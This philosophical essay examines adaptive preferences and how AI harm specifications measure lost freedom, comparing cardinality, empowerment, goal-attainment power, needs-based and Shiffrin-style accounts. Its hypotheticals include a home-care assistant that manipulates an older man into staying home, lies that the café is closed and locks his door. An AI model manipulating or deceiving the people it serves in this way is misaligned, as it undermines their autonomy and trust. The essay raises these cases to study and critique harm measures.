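Several economists have proposed using the preferences a person could *reasonably* have. Medicine is a reasonable career to want, so the ban counts as a loss whatever Bob now thinks. Costella objects that people disagree about what is reasonable. Some versions avoid this disagreement by counting the preferences that enough people in a society, or in the person's own social group, actually hold. But these fail when a whole group has adapted. If hardly any widows in a district expect medical treatment, these versions no longer count the preference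 for it.

Constanze Binder's proposal, which Costella also discusses, derives reasonable preferences from a person's own deeper values. Suppose Bob values helping the sick and working outdoors. Medicine is better for the first and farming for the second, so he could reasonably prefer either. When he adapts, he cares more about working outdoors, but he still thinks medicine is the better way to help the sick. He could therefore still reasonably prefer medicine, so losing that option counts as a loss. London and Heidari's second condition would also protect Bob, because it keeps his ratings for separate goals apart. It is hard to find out how the options rank under each of a person's values, and the person may not know either.

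### Options worth rejecting

Costella's own solution is to count the options that help people express what they care about. An option has this "self-expressive value" if it meets three conditions:

1. The person can compare it with their favourite option.
2. They are not indifferent between the two, meaning that they would not be happy to let a coin decide.
3. It is not worse than their favourite by every value they hold.

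If we call an option essential when it serves Bob's self-expression, both careers are essential before and after he adapts, because choosing farming when he could have been a doctor expresses something about him. He had two essential options before the ban and has one afterwards, so under the rule he has lost freedom whether we use his old preferences or his new ones. This requires much less information than Binder's method. We only need to know whether any of Bob's values still favours medicine, and Costella argues that on the leading theories of adaptive preferences, at least one always will. In these theories, people who adapt may weigh their values differently or deceive themselves about what they want, but each value still ranks the options as before.

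If Bob has adapted only enough to be indifferent between the careers, medicine fails the second condition, and losing it doesn't reduce his self-expression. This is odd, because he would suffer a loss if he preferred either medicine or farming. Costella accepts that an option of this kind might still add to his freedom in some other way.

The proposal also depends on adaptation not changing how options rank on each value. The fox seems to be a counterexample, because he wanted the grapes for their taste and now thinks they taste bad. Costella would answer that, on Elster's account, he would still eat them if he could reach them. But she accepts that some people adapt more deeply, such as a woman in a conservative society who has come to think a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every way. Banning miniskirts would then take away none of her self-expression. Costella treats this "higher-order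 adaptation" as a separate problem, but a harm specification has to deal with both kinds, and long deprivation seems especially likely to produce the higher-order kind.

An assistant could cause the same deeper change. Suppose the older man used to rate cards at the café as his best evening for company. If the assistant persuades him that his friends are tired of him, he may come to rate a phone call above cards for both company and quiet. Cards then fail the third condition, so locking the door does not reduce his self-expression.

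### Is it insulting to call a preference adaptive?

Telling a woman that her preferences are adaptive can sound like telling her that she doesn't know what she wants, and it gives officials an excuse to ignore her. The philosopher Serene Khader has raised this worry. Many writers treat adaptation to oppression as a failure of autonomy, but Costella notes that Khader thinks people often adapt autonomously. For example, a wife who eats last may have judged correctly that if she demanded more food, she would lose something she needs even more.

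Khader therefore considers a preference concerning if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we would not expect them to have formed it in better ones. Bob's preference for farming is harmless by this test, because a farmer can live well. A widow's willingness to go without a doctor is probably concerning, but Khader wants development workers to discuss it with her rather than simply overrule her.

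Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, defends adaptation more broadly. He argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that what matters is how people judge their own preferences. If the older man can no longer climb the hill because of his knees and learns to love reading, he may well be glad of the change. A fox who just stopped wanting the grapes would not be making a mistake either, unless he also believed that ripe grapes were sour.

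Bruckner's test is more respectful of people's own judgement, but it is too permissive. A widow might sincerely approve of expecting little, and Sen says that reducing one's desires can make good sense when there is no hope of satisfying them. Khader's test handles the widow's case better, but it requires a theory of flourishing.

Judging harm may not require us to settle whether a preference is defective. The government took away Bob's option of a career in medicine, whether or not he is now right to prefer farming. If we record that loss, we are criticising the government, not Bob. But using the record to push him into medicine against his will would again risk insulting him.

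The problem also returns when people decide which capabilities matter. Sen's usual answer is those that people "have reason to value". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Khader and Kosko found three readings of this phrase: what people have themselves reasoned to be valuable, what they would value after proper reflection or public discussion, and what is valuable whether they think so or not. If a widow has thought about medical care and decided it is not for her, it doesn't count under the first reading, but it does under the third, despite her decision. The second reading seems the best compromise, but it requires predicting what she would come to think, and the people around her may have adapted in the same way. Sen observes that severe inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived", which also undermines the public discussion he wants to rely on.

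Clark argues in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that writers often cite adaptation as a reason to prefer capabilities to utility, but rarely discuss the serious difficulties it also creates for the capability approach.

### Do measures that ignore preferences escape?

Bob's option count falls from two careers to one. If he could be certain of entering either, his empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0, and so does his goal-attainment power if the two careers are the only goals on the list. These results stay the same when he comes to prefer farming, which is an advantage over measures based on satisfaction.

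But somebody has to write the list of goals. If a developer compiled it by asking people what they want, in a country that has had no medical schools for thirty years, nobody might mention medicine. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, which would have a similar effect. An assistant would give medicine hardly any weight once Bob had lost interest in it. Effective freedom has the same weakness.

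Adaptation can also distort the model of behaviour used to calculate goal-attainment power. Suppose a system learns from people who gave up on medicine long ago, and predicts that even someone who wanted to be a doctor would apply only one time in ten. With an exponent of 2 and no discounting, Bob's power before the ban is then log₂(1 + 0.01), or about 0.014 bits, so the measured loss from the ban is 0.014 bits instead of 1.

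For some people the low prediction may be correct. A girl who has always heard that medicine is not for people like her might not apply even if she longed to be a doctor. By this measure she had lost most of her capability before the ban, so comparing the weeks before and after it would miss the larger loss. Empowerment has the opposite fault, because it treats a career she would never dare to try as fully open to her.

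### Systems that change what people want

The government changed Bob's options, and his preferences adapted to them. An AI system can also change people's preferences while leaving every option open, as the home-care assistant does when it talks the older man out of going to the café.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want, so developers should govern this influence. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw altered the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 United States election became less politically polarized. This evidence is indirect, because neither study tested an AI assistant or measured preferences about how to live.

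In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues put the problem into mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward, but they made the person's reward function part of the state of the world, so that the system's actions can change it. As Kanwal and Tran explain, this showed that existing methods favour a person's preferences from different moments. A system that learns by imitating people favours the preferences they had when they gave the demonstrations. One that learns from ratings favours what they think after dealing with the system, and recommendation systems favour whatever engages people immediately.

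Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that lets a system follow a plan only if the plan is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might have. This rule always permits doing nothing, but it may permit very little else. If the older man might come to hate cards, the assistant couldn't even arrange a game.

Kanwal and Tran want a less restrictive approach. They describe preferences in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and propose five constraints on how a system may affect them. The table applies each constraint to an assistant that has completely talked the man out of playing cards:

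| Constraint | What it requires | Does it catch the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of his preferences should not conflict too much | No, if he now wants and values only quiet evenings |
| Reflective endorsement | He should approve of what happened, judged by his preferences at the end | No, if the persuasion worked |
| Bounded influence | His preferences should stay close to what they would have been under a baseline | Yes, if the baseline leaves out the persuasion |
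| Epistemic integrity | His factual beliefs should not become less accurate | Only if it misled him |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what he wants, the more it should protect his options | No, if it is now sure that he wants to read |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as Bruckner's test, and it looks worse because users rate potentially disempowering conversations above average. The last constraint has a more awkward flaw, since an assistant that simplifies the man's wishes also makes them easier to predict, and then has less reason to keep his options open.

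Most of the protection therefore comes from bounded influence, which limits the following gap at each moment, as well as the sum of the gaps over time:

Gap = distance between his average preferences with the system and his average preferences under the baseline

Suppose his interest in going out would stay at 8 out of 10 under the baseline, and the assistant lowers it by 0.1 a week. If the largest permitted gap is 1, the assistant exceeds the limit in the eleventh week. Unlike a stepwise inaction baseline, this baseline does not reset after each step, so the rule catches gradual persuasion. However, averaging can hide large effects. If the assistant is equally likely to raise his interest to 10 or lower it to 6, the average is still 8 and the gap is zero. Measuring the gap for each possible outcome before averaging would fix this.

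The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Suppose a widow in a village like Singur has an assistant that encourages her to see a doctor about a pain she has learned to ignore. If it succeeds, her preferences move away from what they would have been without it, so the rule treats the encouragement like manipulation. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention helps limit manipulation but is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They say intervention may be needed in such cases, which leaves open who decides which preferences are of this kind.

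An assistant can avoid part of this difficulty by improving the widow's options before trying to change her wishes. It could tell her when the doctor is next in the village and offer to arrange a lift and pay the fee, without arguing that she ought to go. If Elster is right that people who have adapted would still take what they gave up on, she may accept. If she declines, the assistant can repeat the offer another month, but should not take her refusal as proof that she has lost nothing.

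## Which harms do these measures miss, and which do they invent?

Adaptation can hide a harm from any measure that depends on what people want. Measures of options have other blind spots, and they can also record a loss when nobody has suffered a harm. Seven cases test for both kinds of mistake:

- *Pain*: a faulty heating pad gives the older man a severe electric shock for ten seconds. It does no injury, and he can still spend the evening however he likes.
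- *A lie*: the home-care assistant falsely tells him that the café has closed for the winter.
- *A compulsive game*: a company adds a game to his tablet that is very hard to stop playing. Half the time, when he means to do something else, he plays until bedtime.
- *An infant*: a nursery assistant ignores a baby's crying and leaves her hungry all afternoon, with no lasting effects.
- *Cereals*: the man's online shop stops selling one of its forty cereals.
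- *A rival*: the man is the only applicant for a part-time job at the library until his neighbour applies. She is better qualified and gets it.
- *Unused routes*: a driver has five routes to work. A traffic controller, which is an AI system, correctly predicts the one she will take and gives it green lights. The lights on the other four stay red, so she would get stuck on any of them.

The table shows whether each of five specifications records a loss when options and goals are ordinary things, such as an evening of cards. "Thresholds" means London and Heidari's first condition, that at least one decent life remain open.

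| Case | Thresholds | Cardinality rule | Effective freedom | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lie | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compulsive game | Only if he neglects a basic need | No, a gain | No | No, a gain | Yes |
| Infant | Probably | No | Yes | Yes, but not because of the hunger | Yes, but not because of the hunger |
| Cereals | No | Yes | Only if it might be his favourite | Yes | Yes, or a gain if he chooses imperfectly |
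| Rival | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unused routes | No | Yes | No | No, a gain | No |

Thresholds do best on the last three cases, because losing one cereal option doesn't put anyone below a minimum. But they ignore serious losses above the minimum. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, discusses a genius whose brain injury leaves them with average intelligence. The genius is not badly off, but has clearly suffered a harm.

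### Pain and hunger

None of the five specifications detects the shock. Nussbaum's full description of her fourth capability includes being able to avoid pain that does no good, but ten seconds of pain still leaves the man with a decent life. He would have fewer options during the shock because he can do very little, but the same would be true during a ten-second sneezing fit, so counting his options at that moment wouldn't measure the pain.

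We could instead describe his options as whole days, including any pain. Effective freedom then falls, because a day with the shock is worse than the same day without it under any preference he is likely to have. But it falls only because we are now measuring how well his day goes. The cardinality rule still shows no loss, since he has as many possible days as before.

Adding "free of pain" to the list of goals may not fix goal-attainment power either. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state to belong to at least one goal, so some goal must include being in pain. Their measure treats all goals alike, so the shock may replace one reachable goal with another.

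The baby can do little except cry. If her carers used to feed her when she cried and not otherwise, she had 1 bit of empowerment. She has none with an assistant that ignores her, but she would also have none with one that fed her on a perfect schedule whether she cried or not. Goal-attainment power gives the same results if "fed" and "not fed" are the only goals. Both measures detect that nobody responds to her crying but miss whether she is hungry. Effective freedom does better here because it ranks being fed above being hungry even for someone who has no choice.

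### When the options are there but out of reach

Neither the lie nor the game removes any options. Goal-attainment power can detect both because it accounts for false beliefs and imperfect choices. But it rewarded the lie that got two neighbours to clear an icy path, and it would miss a comforting lie that doesn't change what the listener does, such as telling a man that a dead friend had forgiven him.

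The game gives him a fifth way to spend the evening, so his freedom increases under the cardinality rule and his empowerment rises from 2 bits to 2.32. Côté (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, proposes a way to avoid this result. In his example, Willy and Regina can each spend the evening on job applications, logic problems or an essay, or go out drinking with friends. Both have resolved to work. Regina nearly always does, while Willy nearly always gives in and goes out. Standard freedom rankings make them equally free because they have the same four options.

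Côté gives each option a degree of accessibility, the probability that the person will succeed in choosing it if they intend to. The person's freedom is the sum of these probabilities. Regina scores 4. If Willy is certain to go out when he intends to, but succeeds in choosing each of his three work options only one time in five, he scores 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Suppose his friends leave town, and his chance of working rises to 80%. He has lost the option of going out, but his score rises to 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

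By the same method, the older man scores 4 before the game arrives. Afterwards he has a 50% chance of carrying out each of his four original plans and can play the game whenever he likes, so he scores 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3. His goal-attainment power falls from 2 bits to 1. A fall seems right, because the game has made him less able to do what he means to do.

Some philosophers, including Carter, hold that only other people's interference makes a person unfree, so weakness of will does not count. Côté replies that other people can cause the weakness. He gives the example of a corporation that creates cravings and triggers them when it suits the company.

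His proposal is also easier to measure. Nobody can observe the options a person never tries, but the assistant could ask the man at noon what he plans to do and check at ten whether he did it. The timing of the question matters because, as Côté reports the philosopher Richard Holton observing, people who give in to temptation often change their minds first. If the man decides at six that one more game will do no harm, an assistant that asks him then will find that he does what he intends, and will measure no loss.

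The sum also leaves out effort. A man who resists the game every evening, but only after a miserable struggle, has lost no freedom by this measure. Côté accepts this and treats the struggle as a loss of welfare, not of freedom. He also notes the unsettling implication that subliminal messages could make people freer by strengthening their resolve.

*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on an earlier version, points out that the method can also represent poverty, which makes some options harder to reach without ruling them out. It adds that one fully accessible option can outweigh several that are hard to reach, so one certain option scores more than nine options with a 10% chance each. The sum still counts trivial and important options alike, so it does not help with the cereals.

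### Cereals and rivals

Losing one of forty cereals lowers the man's empowerment by only about 0.04 bits. But losing ten lowers it by 0.42 bits, exactly as much as locking his front door, because both remove a quarter of the options in a set. Giving each trivial loss a small score therefore doesn't solve the problem, since enough trivial losses together score as high as a serious one.

Goal-attainment power gives the same figures if he always picks the cereal he wants. If he chooses as imperfectly as he did from the menu of evenings, removing one of the forty cereals raises his power by about 0.02 bits. The measure doesn't show a false harm here, but it would give the same result if the missing cereal were the only one he liked.

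The neighbour's success is a harder case because the man has lost something he wanted. Before she applied, he could have had the job by asking. Every specification except thresholds counts this loss, but none distinguishes it from the loss he would have suffered if she had stolen his application from the letterbox.

### Has the driver lost anything?

The driver can now take one route instead of five, so the cardinality rule records a large loss. Empowerment gives the strangest result, rising from 0 bits to 2.32. When all the routes were open, she would have been at work an hour later whichever she took, so her choice had no influence on where she ended up. Now she would be either at work or stuck at one of four junctions, so her choice can lead to five different places.

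Whether she has lost anything depends on what would happen if she wanted to take another route. Suppose the controller predicts which route she wants. If she had wanted to drive past the lake, the lights on the lake road would have been green. She can then take whichever route she wants, even though four of the five are closed at any moment.

Côté describes the reverse case, where a mind-reading enemy blocks only what he intends to do. Most of his options are open at any moment, but he can never use the one he wants. Carter would count the options likely to be open, which makes Côté almost as free as he would be without the enemy. Côté's own measure gives him very little freedom and would give the driver all five routes, and both results seem right.

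Now suppose the controller sets the lights according to her habits. Because she has taken the ring road every day for years, it keeps the lights on the lake road red even on the day she wants to see the lake. She has then lost four routes, just as the man who always reads loses his evening at the café if the assistant locks the door regardless of what he wants. Until the day she wants to see the lake, a log of her journeys would look the same with either controller.

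Even a controller that follows her intentions will sometimes make mistakes. If it is wrong about one journey in a thousand and she makes 500 a year, she has about a 39% chance of getting stuck at least once in any given year. She also depends on its operator to keep following her wishes. On Pettit's theory, this dependence makes her less free even if nothing ever goes wrong.

### If every lost liberty is a harm

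McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, discuss a scope problem for Mill's harm principle. If harm to others is always a reason for coercion, even when it is not a sufficient one, a broad definition of harm gives the state a reason to interfere with almost anything. They are mainly concerned with definitions that count offending people or expressing contempt for them as harm.

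Defining harm as lost options creates the same problem on a larger scale. People take options from one another whenever they buy the last ticket, marry somebody or apply for a job. An assistant that obeyed a strict rule against such harm could not show the neighbour the library's advertisement. But withholding it would take an option from her, so the assistant would break the rule either way.

McLeod and colleagues propose defining harm in terms of needs. They call a need *absolute* if whoever has it cannot give it up. A hunger striker, for example, can refuse food but still needs it. On their account, an agent harms someone by causing or prolonging bodily damage that reduces the person's power to meet such needs, or surroundings that interfere with using that power. Harm to people also includes interference with two "moral powers" described by Rawls, the abilities to judge what is just and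 to form a conception of a good life.

This definition excludes the doubtful harms, because nobody needs a fortieth cereal and a man with an adequate pension does not need a job at the library. It also applies to babies and animals. But McLeod and colleagues hold that a mild, fleeting pain can be bad without being a harm, because it may not interfere with meeting any need. The definition seems to imply the same about a severe ten-second shock that does no damage, which is much harder to accept.

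Their examples support different conclusions about the locked door. They think captivity usually harms a jaguar, even a well-fed one, because it cannot hunt. This suggests that the lock harms the man even if the assistant brings him everything he needs. But some laws stop members of an ethnic group from travelling within their own country. In their view, these laws disrespect people who would never have left their villages but do not harm them, because the laws have no effect on them. The man who would have stayed in to read is more like these villagers than like the jaguar. A specification based on needs would therefore require a separate rule against disrespect to protect him.

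### A gap between a person and their will

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin starts from the idea that avoiding harm to people usually matters more than benefiting them. Definitions of harm that compare a person's situation with a baseline have trouble explaining this. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on her work, ending up with a well-being of 421 instead of 422 counts as a harm, while ending up with 0 instead of −5 counts as a benefit. Yet preventing the first change doesn't seem more urgent than bringing about the second. Measures of lost options have the same difficulty, because they count losing one of forty cereals to choose from as a harm, but giving a prisoner a second book as only a benefit.

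Shiffrin (2012) suggests in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* that harms are conditions that create a serious gap between a person's will and their experience, life or circumstances. Pain qualifies because it intrudes on people against their will. The compulsive game probably does too, since she thinks a persistent desire can be a harm if the person disowns it but cannot get rid of it. The missing cereal doesn't qualify, because people can have many unmet preferences without their lives becoming foreign to them. On the library job, she argues that people who willingly enter a competition accept that they may lose.

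She also has reservations about Raz's view that harm consists in impeding autonomy. It can be too broad, because not every obstacle to shaping one's own life is a harm, and it tends to leave out temporary pain. Both criticisms also apply to measures of lost options.

Rabenberg argues that Shiffrin's definition is also both too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because mice probably have no will, but people can certainly harm them. Breaking the arm of a severely depressed man who no longer wills anything also harms him. The definition is too broad because a parent who calls a child in from playing in the mud frustrates the child's will without harming the child. Shiffrin allows that damage harms plants and insects in an extended sense, but says she is interested in a core notion of harm to individuals. Rabenberg replies that killing and injury are central cases of harm, not extended ones.

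Shiffrin's account, like measures based on preferences, fails when the will itself changes. Rabenberg adds that the genius's injury might also leave the victim with average ambitions, so that no gap opens between will and circumstances. No gap opens either if the assistant persuades the man to stay at home before it locks the door.

### A definition or a component?

Measures of lost options miss the shock. Shiffrin's account detects it but misses the lock after successful persuasion, which the cardinality rule and empowerment detect. Developers therefore have good reason to treat lost options as one component of harm and to check separately for pain and injury, unmet needs, deception and loss of self-control.

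A philosopher might object that this is only a list, but that matters less for a harm specification than for a theory of harm, because a specification has to recognise harms whether or not it explains them. It can therefore combine measures that work in different ways. Even for theories, Rabenberg accepts Ben Bradley's proposal that they should explain what all harms have in common only as a guideline, and allows that some harms may be of their own kind.

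The components should stay separate, because adding them into one score would let an assistant make up for a painful shock by offering the man another way to spend his evening. The record of lost options should also exclude trivial ones, and Jones and Sugden's test of what a reasonable person might choose would help. The test would still count the man's lost chance at the library job, because plenty of reasonable people would want it. To judge the neighbour's case, the developer needs a rule about fair competition, which no measure of freedom can provide. Under that rule, her assistant was right to help her apply, even though the record would show the man's loss.
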